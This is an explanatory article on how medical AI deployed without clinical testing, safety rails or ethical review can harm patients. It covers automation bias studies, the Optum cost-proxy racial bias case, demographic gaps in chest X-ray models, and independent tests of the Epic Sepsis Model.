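# Harms from medical AI released without safety checks or ethical review

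## How a missing safeguard turns into harm to a patient

Medical AI is software that has learned patterns from health records, images or text and uses them to produce information for a patient's care, such as a risk score, a reading of an X-ray, a draft of the doctor's notes or an answer to a question about symptoms. Hospitals use it for diagnosis, screening, triage and paperwork. Insurers use it when deciding what to pay for, and people consult chatbots with no clinician present. It can harm patients when a developer, hospital or insurer puts it into use without adequate clinical testing, built-in limits or ethical review.

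Clinical testing shows whether a tool works for the patients it will be used on and whether they benefit from its use. In external validation, researchers (preferably not the tool's makers) test it on patients from places or periods not included in the data used to build it. In a silent trial, a hospital runs the tool on live patient data but hides the output from clinicians, so it can measure errors before they affect care. A randomized trial compares outcomes for patients with and without the tool.

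Safety rails are built-in limits that keep a tool from acting outside what its makers have shown it can do safely. For example, a scan-reading program might return no result for a type of scan nobody has tested it on. In an ethical review, people who are independent of a project and can stop it examine its risks, its fairness and the consent of those affected. In US research, the reviewers are often an institutional review board (IRB), a committee that must approve much research on people before it starts. Many other countries call this a research ethics committee.

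A tool can have one of these safeguards and lack the others. A chatbot that does well in tests may still have no safeguard for a user who describes an overdose, and an accurate model may have been built using records that patients never agreed to share.

### Five stages from flaw to harm

A missing safeguard leads to harm only if a flaw in the AI reaches a patient. *From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026) divides that route into five stages. It begins with an upstream vulnerability, such as unrepresentative data, a badly chosen prediction target or a software change. The flaw then appears in the AI's behaviour as a wrong classification, an omission or false confidence. Next, clinicians accept, question or check the output, or don't get to it at all. Their response changes a decision about testing, treatment, referral or discharge. Finally, the changed decision may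 cause harm, which in this paper includes delayed care, unequal access and loss of privacy as well as physical injury. Real events can skip stages or return to earlier ones. The scheme is an argued synthesis of selected studies, and nobody has yet tested whether hospitals that adopt it injure fewer people, but it is useful for tracing a particular failure.

In an invented case, a company trains a program to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays, using images from one large hospital where patients stand in front of a fixed machine. A smaller hospital buys the program and uses it on all patients, including those too unsteady to stand, who are X-rayed on a trolley with a portable machine. The portable images are fainter and the training data included few like them, so the program underestimates the chance of pneumonia in these patients. It gives one of them, a 74-year-old man, a 4% chance. The doctor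 on duty suspected pneumonia because of his cough and fever, but she has eleven other patients waiting, so she relies on the program's estimate and sends him home without antibiotics. Two days later an ambulance brings him back with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

Sebin and Karaman Sebin pair each stage with a "gate", a check at which someone can stop the flaw. Here the company could have added portable images to its data, or an ethics committee could have asked whether frail patients would bear the risk of a program built on data from healthier ones. A month's silent trial at the smaller hospital would probably have exposed the missed pneumonias, and a safety rail could have blocked any score on a portable image. The doctor could have overruled the program, and would have been more likely to if she knew how it fails and had time to think. A radiologist who read the night's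 films in the morning could have telephoned the man at home. An incident report that named the program and its version would have come too late to help him, but could have protected later patients.

### What the accuracy figures measure

A silent trial produces counts. Suppose the hospital runs the pneumonia program on 1,000 patients, 100 of whom turn out to have the disease:

| | Pneumonia | No pneumonia | Total |
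|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 90 | 170 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 810 | 830 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of people with a condition whom a tool flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. Specificity is the share of people without the condition whom it does not flag, here 810 of 900, or 90%. Positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flagged people who have the condition, is much lower, at 80 of 170, or 47%. More than half the alarms are false because healthy patients far outnumber sick ones. In a clinic where only 10 patients in 1,000 had pneumonia, the same program would flag 8 of them along with 99 healthy people, and its PPV would drop to about 7%. A seller could truthfully quote the same sensitivity and specificity in both places.

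Many tools give each patient a score, and the hospital chooses the cut-off above which the score triggers an alarm. A lower cut-off catches more sick patients but raises more false alarms. To compare models without fixing a cut-off, researchers use the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). It equals the chance that a model scores a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The AUROC doesn't measure how many alarms a nurse will get in a shift, or whether they arrive early enough to help.

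### Harmless errors and harmful accuracy

All of these figures describe the output, which is only the second of the five stages. For *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (2026), Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues had physicians review 1,469 consultations at 16 primary care clinics in Kenya where staff could ask an assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4o to comment on their notes. The reviewers judged 115 of the replies (7.8%) potentially harmful, most often because they recommended an unsuitable medicine. Clinicians adopted some or all of the harmful advice in 67 of those cases and did not act on it in the other 48. Follow-up found no patient harmed by it, but 67 cases are too few to rule out occasional injuries. If such advice injured one patient in a hundred, there would be about an even chance of seeing no injury in 67 cases. The reviewers also had safety concerns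 about 37% of the notes that clinicians wrote before consulting the assistant, and they credited it with reducing or removing a risk in 118 consultations.

Correct output can also harm patients. A screening program that rightly finds more suspicious lumps may send so many people for biopsy that the most urgent cases wait too long. Less obviously, accurate predictions can lead to harmful treatment decisions. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with radiotherapy for people dying of cancer. A hospital wants to spare patients a burdensome treatment that won't help them, so it builds a model that predicts six-month survival from the speed of tumour growth and treats only those with a good prognosis. The predictions are right because fast-growing tumours kill sooner. But these tumours also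 respond better to radiation, so the hospital withholds treatment from the patients whom radiation would have helped.

The usual monitoring would reveal little of this harm. In an invented example, 70 of 100 patients with slow tumours survive six months with or without radiotherapy, while of 100 with fast tumours, 40 survive with it and 20 without. When the hospital treated everyone, the model's AUROC was 0.65. Under the new policy, patients with fast tumours go without radiotherapy and 20 more of them die, yet the AUROC rises to 0.75 because the survival gap between the two groups has widened. Conversely, the AUROC can fall when doctors use a risk score to choose people for a treatment that works, because fewer of those people then fall ill. Van Amsterdam and colleagues proved their results for a simplified setting, with one yes-or-no patient feature and a hospital that had previously treated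 everyone or no one. In that setting, good performance on past data, including in external validation, does not guarantee that acting on a model helps patients.

### When clinicians follow wrong advice

The doctor in the pneumonia case was the last check before the man went home, and she had the right diagnosis in mind until the program contradicted it. Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's output when they should question it. Researchers first described it in aviation, according to the review *Augmentation or erosion*. It can lead clinicians to follow wrong advice despite the evidence in front of them, or to do nothing because no alarm sounded.

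In a randomized study published in the medical journal JAMA in 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues measured how AI advice affected the diagnoses of 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, participants read real cases of acute respiratory failure, with chest X-rays, and judged whether the patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. On their own they were right 73% of the time. Advice from a reasonably accurate model raised that by 2.9 percentage points. Advice from deliberately biased models, one of which rated pneumonia likely in anyone aged 80 or over, lowered it by 11.3 points. The Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital doctors, reported that most of the loss was in specificity, meaning that clinicians diagnosed illnesses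 the patients did not have.

Half the participants also saw a heatmap showing which parts of the X-ray the model used for each prediction. For the biased models, the heatmaps highlighted clearly irrelevant features, such as low bone density, and the researchers expected people to notice. Accuracy still fell by 9.1 points. This was a web survey with planted errors and no patients at risk, so it shows what clinicians may do when the advice is bad but doesn't measure how often real tools give bad advice.

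Experience and training do not fully protect doctors from wrong AI advice. *Augmentation or erosion* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings dropped from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced. In a trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, all 44 doctors had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Those who received ChatGPT advice with errors in three of six cases still scored 14 points lower than those who received sound advice.

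Showing the sources behind an AI's answer can both help and mislead physicians. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology physicians used an assistant that cited its sources, and their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But when the physician had been right and the assistant was wrong, physicians kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases if no citation seemed to support the assistant, and in only 8 of 23 if one did. The gap is wide, though the numbers are small. Warnings tied to the individual answer look more promising. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial with 72 physicians in which half the cases contained errors. Showing a traffic-light rating of each recommendation's likely accuracy, along with the chatbot's benchmark score, raised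 diagnostic scores by 7.6 points.

The harm from automation bias depends heavily on how often the tool is wrong. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment in which pathology experts estimated the tumour content of tissue samples, bad advice overturned a correct judgment in 38 of 560 assessments, about 7%. In the randomized trial reported in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), where the model was wrong only 120 times, the figure was 12 of 5,264, about 0.2%. Having a clinician sign off each output is therefore a poor substitute for testing the model first.

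### Grades of evidence

The evidence for claims about harm from medical AI varies widely in strength. The strongest is a measured effect on patients, which usually requires a trial. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports one from Kenyan clinics. Researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, who diagnose and prescribe but are not physicians, to work with or without an AI assistant, and enrolled 9,691 patients. Treatment failed within 14 days in 2.2% of patients with the assistant and 2.0% without it. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of treatment failure were lower with the assistant, but the difference was compatible with chance. Independent reviewers linked none of the 33 hospitalizations and deaths to the tool. The trial was too small to detect rare harms, and finding modest differences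 in such events would take more than 100,000 patients.

Measurements of a tool's error, such as outside tests of a widely sold sepsis alarm, rank below that. They show how often the tool fails, but not what happens at the later stages of the pathway. Experiments that test clinicians on written cases cover one more stage, but they don't measure effects on patients.

An adverse event report notifies a regulator that a device was involved in an injury or malfunction, but it doesn't establish the cause. The same limit applies to the reports Reuters described in *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries*, which involved at least 10 injuries during sinus operations with an AI-equipped navigation system. An allegation in a lawsuit is the weakest evidence because it is one party's account that a court has not yet weighed, though litigation can reveal internal documents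 that outsiders would otherwise never see.

No reliable figure exists for how often medical AI injures patients. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, warns in *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database* that adverse event reports alone cannot show how common an event is, because many events go unreported and nobody records how often clinicians use each device. In 2026 the FDA began moving its reports to a single platform that publishes them in real time, which makes them easier to search but does not add the missing data on device use. Reports involving AI are also hard to find because device naming systems have no codes for AI, according to *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence*. Software that does not legally count as a medical device may never appear in these databases.

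Hospitals and researchers often lack the data to tell whether a medical AI system harms patients. A speaker quoted in Healthcare Innovation's *Merging AI Risk Management Into Patient Safety Reporting* said many health systems have no consistent way to link a safety incident to a particular AI system. Of the 11 studies in the review *AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems in Primary Care*, two planned in advance to monitor adverse events, and none reported how often clinicians overrode the AI. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite a count in which 1,048 of 4,609 published studies of language models in medicine used real patient data, and 19 of those 1,048 were prospective randomized trials.

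The patient-safety nonprofit ECRI expanded its reporting network in 2026 to collect AI errors. In its survey of 124 people, mostly safety and quality leaders, 9% said that an AI error had reached a patient or affected care, according to AuntMinnie's *ECRI expands reporting network to track AI errors in patient care*. This figure is a share of respondents, so it can't be used to calculate a rate per patient.

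## Predicting cost instead of illness, and other errors that fall on one group

Some flaws in medical AI tools come from the choice of what to predict. The quantity that matters, such as how ill a person will be next year, is often hard to measure, so developers use a proxy that is easier to measure. If the proxy tracks the real quantity less closely in one group of patients, the tool can do well on accuracy tests and still fail that group. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) showed that a program US hospitals used to choose patients for extra care favoured White patients over equally ill Black patients because it predicted cost instead of illness.

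### How the algorithm chose patients

Many US hospitals run care-management programs that give people with complex illnesses dedicated nurses, extra primary care appointments and help coordinating their treatment. The programs are expensive, so hospitals want to reserve them for the patients who will benefit most. They assume these are the patients with the greatest needs, and they buy software to find them.

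The software in this case was Impact Pro, according to Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* (2019). Optum, a division of UnitedHealth Group, which also owns the largest US health insurer, sold it. The algorithm took in a year of each patient's insurance claims, which listed age, sex, diagnoses, procedures, medicines and costs, but not race. It used them to predict the patient's total medical spending the following year, and the hospital treated the prediction as a risk score. Patients above the 97th percentile automatically qualified for the program. The hospital sent background information on those above the 55th to their primary care doctors and asked whether the patients would benefit from enrolling.

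Cost is a plausible proxy for illness, since sicker people generally receive more care and the programs exist partly to save money. It was also the industry's usual choice. When the Society of Actuaries compared ten widely used algorithms, it judged them by how well they predicted cost. A machine-learning model trained to predict cost would have the same problem as Optum's algorithm, which an analyst quoted in Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias* described as a rules-based system and not AI.

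Spending reflects the care people get, which can be less than the care they need. At the hospital in the study, Black patients cost an average of $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Less of the money went on surgery and specialists, and more on emergency visits and dialysis. Everyone in the study had insurance, so Obermeyer and colleagues point to other likely barriers, including transport, work and childcare, distrust of the health system and doctors' own biases. Claims data don't show whether a patient who never saw a specialist needed to see one. The algorithm correctly predicted lower spending for many Black patients, but the hospital took low spending to mean low need.

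### What the researchers found

The study covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients at one large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The researchers had the algorithm's inputs and scores, which outsiders rarely get to see, and linked them to each patient's later costs, diagnoses and laboratory results. At the 97th percentile of the algorithm's scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same score.

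To see how much this affected selection, the researchers simulated swapping the healthiest White patients above the cut-off for sicker Black patients below it, until the next pair were equally ill. The Black share of patients who automatically qualified rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The swaps used data on how ill each patient turned out to be, which no algorithm has in advance, so 46.5% shows the size of the gap, not what a better algorithm would achieve.

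### Passing the test for cost and failing it for health

A common test of a risk score is calibration by group: people with the same score should have the same average outcome, whichever group they belong to. In symbols,

E[Y | R, W] = E[Y | R, B]

where E is the average, Y the outcome, R the risk score, and W and B stand for White and Black patients. The answer depends on what Y is. An invented example with two patients, each typical of her group at this score, shows how a model can pass the test for cost and fail it for health:

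| | White patient | Black patient |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted cost (the score R) | $12,000 | $12,000 |
| Actual cost the next year | $12,000 | $12,000 |
| Chronic conditions | 3 | 5 |

The model passes when Y is cost, because the two sides are equal, but fails when Y is the number of chronic conditions, because 3 does not equal 5. Spending in this example is $4,000 per condition for White patients and $2,400 for Black patients. If the cut-off for extra care is a predicted cost of $16,000, a White patient qualifies with four conditions, while a Black patient needs seven. Improving the cost prediction would not help, because the prediction is already perfect.

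The real algorithm behaved similarly, though with a smaller gap in health. Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995 at the median score, and $35,541 and $34,059 in the top 5% of scores. An auditor who checked the predictions only against costs would have found little wrong. Leaving race out of the inputs did not prevent the bias, because the difference in spending was in the outcome the algorithm was built to predict.

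### Changing the target

Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three new models on the hospital's data, each with a different target. All three left out race. The researchers tested the models on patients held back from training, and the table shows which of these patients each model placed in the top 3% of risk.

| What the model predicted | Black share of the top group | Top group's share of all active chronic conditions | Top group's share of all costs |
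|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 10.5% | 16.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 13.0% | 14.2% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 14.8% | 12.1% |

Predicting illness instead of total cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the top group. Patients in the new top group accounted for more of the population's chronic illness and less of its spending, a sensible tradeoff for a program meant to help the sickest patients.

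The researchers contacted the manufacturer only after finishing their analysis. The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own national data, covering 3,695,943 commercially insured patients, and confirmed the result. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer then tried a target that combined predicted health with predicted cost, which reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758. At the time of publication, they were working on a version for future release, and the researchers were not being paid for this work.

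In public, the company was more defensive. The Star Tribune reported that UnitedHealth Group said the researchers had confirmed its model was highly predictive of cost, "which is what it was designed to do". That is true, but hospitals were using the score to decide who needed care. An Optum spokesman quoted in PBS's *Racially-biased medical algorithm prioritizes white patients over black patients* added that such tools should never replace a doctor's knowledge of the patient. Doctors at the hospital had a say, but they corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Picking at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, a difference compatible with chance. Picking those with the most predicted chronic conditions at each score level would have given 26.9%.

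New York's insurance and health regulators wrote to UnitedHealth Group on October 25, 2019, the day *Science* published the study. They told the company to show that the algorithm was not discriminatory or stop using it.

### How far one hospital's results apply

The patients came from a single hospital, and the analyst quoted by Fierce Healthcare asked whether the fault lay in the tool or in how that hospital used it. The manufacturer found the same bias in the scores when it repeated the analysis on national data, which largely settles that the tool was at fault. The replication doesn't show how other hospitals used the scores to decide who got extra care, and some may have relied on them less. The study measured who qualified for that care but didn't follow the patients who missed out to see whether they became sicker as a result.

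Not every risk score has this fault. Milliman, a consulting firm that sells competing models, tested two of its own in 2020 using the definition from the *Science* study and reported no sign of racial bias. Milliman was checking its own products, but the result is plausible because both models work from diagnoses. The choice of inputs also matters, according to a later reanalysis of the case, *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*. For instance, living far from a hospital might predict lower spending without predicting better health. Adding distance to the model could then improve its cost forecasts while making it worse at finding ill people.

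Predicting diagnoses instead of costs doesn't remove the problem completely, because a diagnosis is also a proxy for illness. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) gives diabetes as an example. Doctors can only diagnose people who come to see them, so records miss more cases in groups that visit less often. A model trained to predict a doctor's diagnosis from age, race and body mass index underestimated the true risk in every group, and the error was largest for Black, Asian and Hispanic patients. The count of chronic conditions in the Obermeyer study probably has the same weakness. If it missed more illness among Black patients, the true gap was wider than the reported 4.8 conditions against 3.8.

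### Chest X-rays and the shared cut-off

Chest X-ray models can make more errors for one group even when they are built to predict disease itself. A 2021 study by Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found that these models more often classified ill patients as healthy if they were female, young, Black, Hispanic or insured through Medicaid, the US program for people on low incomes. Critics replied that the comparison is hard to interpret because groups differ in how common disease is and in how accurately it is labeled in the records.

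More recent audits have found similar gaps in newer models. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, tested CheXzero, a research model that learned from X-rays without any disease labels, which they hoped would make it less likely to pick up human labelling biases. On 666 images from Stanford, it matched or beat three radiologists overall, with an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.94 on three findings. But how often it missed disease varied much more between groups than it did for the radiologists. In a Spanish dataset, the gap between women and men exceeded 5 percentage points for 31 of 48 findings. The model's internal data also revealed a patient's race far better than chance, whereas radiologists looking at the same images did little better than guessing. This may help explain the gaps, though it doesn't prove that the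 model uses race in diagnosis.

A larger audit suggests that much of the problem lies in the cut-off. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues, 2026) compared 117 chest X-ray models on patients from a hospital in Boston and one at Stanford. Within each hospital, no model had a statistically significant difference in AUROC between racial groups, so there was no clear sign that the models were worse at telling sick from healthy in any group. But false alarm rates differed significantly between groups in 107 models in Boston and 54 at Stanford. In Boston, the typical gap between the groups with the highest and lowest false alarm rates was 12 false alarms per 100 X-rays without the finding.

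This can happen when a model gives lower scores to both sick and healthy patients in one group. It still ranks the sick above the healthy within that group, but a cut-off shared by everyone is then too high for them, so they get fewer false alarms and more of their disease goes unflagged. Among Boston patients under 40, the typical model wrongly flagged 13 of 100 clear X-rays from Hispanic patients and 28 of 100 from White patients. Of the X-rays that did have a finding, it caught 50 of 100 from Hispanic patients and 70 of 100 from White patients.

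The evidence for unequal misses is weaker than for unequal false alarms. Fewer X-rays show any given finding than lack it, and the racial differences in sensitivity were not statistically significant at either hospital. The group most often missed also differed between hospitals. Sensitivity was lowest for Hispanic patients in 61 of the 117 models in Boston, and for Black patients in 69 at Stanford, where the data included no Hispanic test patients. A hospital therefore can't assume that another hospital's audit applies to its own patients. Pooling data across hospitals can also mislead. When Lotfinia and colleagues combined all the data, 40 models appeared to rank some racial groups worse than others, but the effect disappeared within each hospital.

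The evidence is mixed on whether training on more varied data reduces these errors. Lotfinia and colleagues found that pretraining on equal numbers of X-rays from each racial group left the gap in false alarms about as large as before. But Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, reduced differences in AUROC by 29% to 96.5%, depending on the finding, by choosing which groups to collect more X-rays from. These results are compatible because more data can help when a model ranks one group's images poorly, but may do nothing about a badly placed cut-off.

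Moving the cut-off helps only partly. *Who Gets Missed in the Tail?* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) looked at rare findings, which the models missed most. Changing how scores were turned into decisions cut the share of rare findings missed from 87% to 74% and lowered the miss rate in the worst-served groups by sex, age, race and insurance. At that rate, the models are still a poor safeguard for anyone with a rare finding.

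### What buyers can find out

Most of these audits tested research models. Hospitals usually can't look up how well the commercial products they buy work for different groups. Walston, Takita and colleagues (2026), in *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI*, examined 545 published tests of 252 radiology products. Only 77 gave both the number of patients and the product's performance by sex, age or race, and only 8 did so by race or ethnicity. Newer studies were not significantly better. In Japan, none of the 20 approved products in *Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software* came with performance figures by age, sex or ethnicity.

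An overall figure can hide a great deal. If a group makes up a share x of the people with a disease, the lowest sensitivity it could have is

1 − (1 − overall sensitivity) / x

A widely tested chest X-ray product had an average sensitivity of 84% in studies where 47% of patients were women. Walston and colleagues calculated that its sensitivity for women could be as low as 66%. A product with an overall sensitivity of 85% could miss every case in a group that makes up 14% of patients. These are mathematical limits, not estimates of how the product performs, but a buyer who has only the overall figure cannot rule them out.

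Some products have been tested by subgroup and appear to treat groups evenly. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (2026), a study of 45,602 women, found no notable differences between AI and human readers across groups defined by age, ethnicity, deprivation and other features. But 25 of the 29 subgroups had fewer than 300 cancers, too few to measure sensitivity precisely.

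There is also little evidence from practice on how to repair a biased tool. *Strategies for mitigating artificial intelligence bias in healthcare* (Gadhoumi, Senior and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 35 studies published up to November 2022. Most reported that their method reduced bias, but none had tested it in clinical use.

### The test that would have exposed the fault

The developer could have detected the fault in the care-management algorithm before launch, without a trial or any risk to patients. It could have run the algorithm on old records, grouped patients by score, and compared how ill Black and White patients with the same score turned out to be, paying most attention to scores near the cut-offs. This is the calibration test with health as Y. It works only if Y is not the quantity the model predicts. The algorithm would have passed a silent trial or an external validation that compared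 predicted with actual costs.

Since diagnoses can undercount illness, the comparison should also include direct measurements such as blood pressure and blood sugar, although these too exist only for patients who were tested. The same records can show which patients would gain or lose a place if the model were trained to predict something else.

Developers can check a target even earlier, before they train the full model. Gulamali and colleagues devised a method that uses a small sample to estimate how hard each group's data are for a model to learn. If the estimates differ between Black and White patients whom a target labels high-risk, the target may be picking out different kinds of patient in each group. When they tried the method on the Obermeyer case with 1,024 patients, it flagged total cost as a biased target and found no significant difference for chronic conditions. They already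 knew the right answer, so the method still needs to be tested on a new tool.

The manufacturer already had everything it needed to make the simpler comparison. It checked its own national data for illness as well as cost only after the researchers contacted it, and it found the bias.

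## Hospital prediction models sold before independent testing

The Epic Sepsis Model was meant to warn that a patient was about to develop sepsis, but it often did this poorly at hospitals whose data Epic had not used to build it. This was a more basic problem than that of Optum's algorithm, which predicted cost accurately. Hundreds of US hospitals were using the Epic model before independent researchers published a test of it.

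Sepsis contributes to about a third of hospital deaths in the United States. Prompt antibiotics and fluids save lives, but the early signs are vague, so hospitals want software that can detect sepsis sooner. Epic Systems, the largest US supplier of electronic health records, released its sepsis model in 2018. Several times an hour, the model calculates a score from 0 to 100 from each patient's record. A score at or above the hospital's cut-off alerts a doctor or nurse.

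Much decision-support software is exempt from US device review, so buyers had to rely largely on Epic's own figures. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 from three sites, according to *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026).

### The Michigan test

In June 2021, University of Michigan researchers published what they called the first independent validation of Epic's sepsis prediction model. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* reported that 170 Epic customers, representing hundreds of hospitals, were already using the model. The researchers examined about 38,500 stays at their own hospital in 2018 and 2019, of which 2,552 involved sepsis. The model's AUROC was 0.63, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. At the hospital's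 cut-off, it missed about 1,700 patients with sepsis (33% sensitivity, 83% specificity). It raised an alarm in nearly 7,000 stays, or 18% of the total, and 12% of those stays involved sepsis.

The researchers also found that the model had flagged 183 patients with sepsis whom clinicians had not treated in time. These patients made up 7% of all the sepsis cases, which the researchers took as a sign of how little the model added. An Epic spokesperson quoted by the trade publication TechTarget cited the same number in the model's defence, saying that in real use the model would probably have identified 183 patients who might otherwise have been missed. But staff would have had to assess about 38 flagged patients to find each of the 183.

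Tests elsewhere gave similar or worse results, with AUROCs from 0.54 to 0.72 across nine other hospitals. According to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, the model did worst where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several illnesses at once. This may be because sepsis is harder to detect in people who are already very sick. Patel and colleagues combined those nine hospitals with two Michigan studies and got an average AUROC of 0.65, well below Epic's range.

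*External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) examined 145,885 visits to two public emergency departments in Houston. The model never issued an alert for 3,180 of the 5,433 patients with sepsis. Half of the alerts for the other 2,253 came after sepsis had begun, and the median warning time was zero minutes.

### A model that detects the doctor's suspicion

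Much of the gap between Epic's figures and everyone else's comes from how Epic built the model. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, described two faults. Epic trained the model to recognize cases that hospitals had billed as sepsis, using billing codes as a proxy for sepsis much as cost was used as a proxy for illness, but billing habits vary between hospitals and departments. Epic also set the start of sepsis at the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. The model therefore learned to predict which cases of sepsis doctors would notice and when they would notice them.

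A third fault, which made this worse, was that the model used antibiotic orders as an input. Doctors order antibiotics when they already suspect an infection. Researchers call this label leakage, because the input data contains information about the answer the model is supposed to predict.

In a hypothetical case, a woman comes into hospital with a kidney infection. At 2:00 pm her doctor notices that her blood pressure is falling and orders a blood culture and antibiotics. At 2:20 the model processes the new orders, and her risk score rises above the alert threshold. At 3:00 her laboratory results show organ damage, and she meets the formal criteria for sepsis. A conventional test would count the alert as predicting sepsis 40 minutes early, even though the doctor had already recognised the problem and ordered treatment.

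Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how much of the model's accuracy came from such cases. They calculated the same figures three times for 77,582 stays at the Michigan hospital, discarding more of the late scores each time. They counted an order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test (a blood test used to assess sepsis) as a sign that clinicians suspected sepsis.

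| Scores counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before the first sign that clinicians suspected sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In the period when a warning would have been most useful, the model was no better than guessing.

Some of this drop would affect any model, because a patient's record contains less information early in the stay. To account for this, the researchers built a simple model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits but ignored doctors' orders. It did about as well as Epic's commercial model, but its AUROC fell less, from 0.60 to 0.51, compared with a fall from 0.62 to 0.47 for Epic's. The larger fall suggests that Epic's model relied on clinicians' behaviour, though the study covered only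 one medical center.

Singh said that Epic wasn't wrong in its analysis and that the two sides defined sepsis differently. A later outside study by Cull and colleagues, which like Epic identified sepsis from diagnosis codes, found an AUROC of 0.83, the top of Epic's published range. Both results measured how well the model's predictions matched hospitals' coding, but hospitals were buying the model for early warning of sepsis.

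### Epic's reply

Epic said the Michigan researchers had not done the tuning that should come before real use, and had chosen a low cut-off suited to a rapid response team that wants to flag more patients. It said a higher cut-off would give doctors and nurses fewer false alarms. But the cut-off of 6 was within Epic's recommended range of 5 to 8, and raising it would have made the model miss even more than the two thirds of cases it already missed. The cut-off also can't explain the AUROC of 0.63, because AUROC doesn't depend on a cut-off. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the first version had fixed weights, which left a hospital little to tune apart from the cut-off.

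Epic also argued that hospitals should compare the model with the tools it replaces. MedCity News (2021) reported that the company pointed to a study at UCHealth, a Colorado hospital group, in which the model was more accurate than the early warning score already in use there. In Healthcare IT News' *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research*, the director said that UCHealth had 19% fewer alerts with the model than with the older score. The comparison is reasonable because older scores also raise many false alarms. The results justify choosing the model over a worse tool at UCHealth, but they don't support using the model at other hospitals without testing it there.

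Epic also rejected the charge of secrecy, saying that customer hospitals could see the full formula and the accuracy data, but researchers outside those hospitals did not have access to this information.

### The second version

Epic began work on a replacement in February 2021, four months before the Michigan results appeared, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*. It released version 2 in 2022. The new version combines many small decision trees and can learn from each hospital's records. Epic also replaced its definition of sepsis with an international standard, Sepsis-3, which requires a suspected infection and worsening organ function.

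*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, February 2026) reports the largest test of version 2. The test covered 227,091 hospital and emergency department encounters at four US health systems, all of which had trained the model on local data. To compare the sites fairly, the researchers chose a target of catching 60% of sepsis cases and found the score that would meet it at each site.

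| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters | 32,642 | 36,211 | 54,420 | 103,818 |
| Share with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity at that score | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| PPV at that score | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Median warning before sepsis | 7.3 hours | 10.3 hours | 1.9 hours | 4.2 hours |

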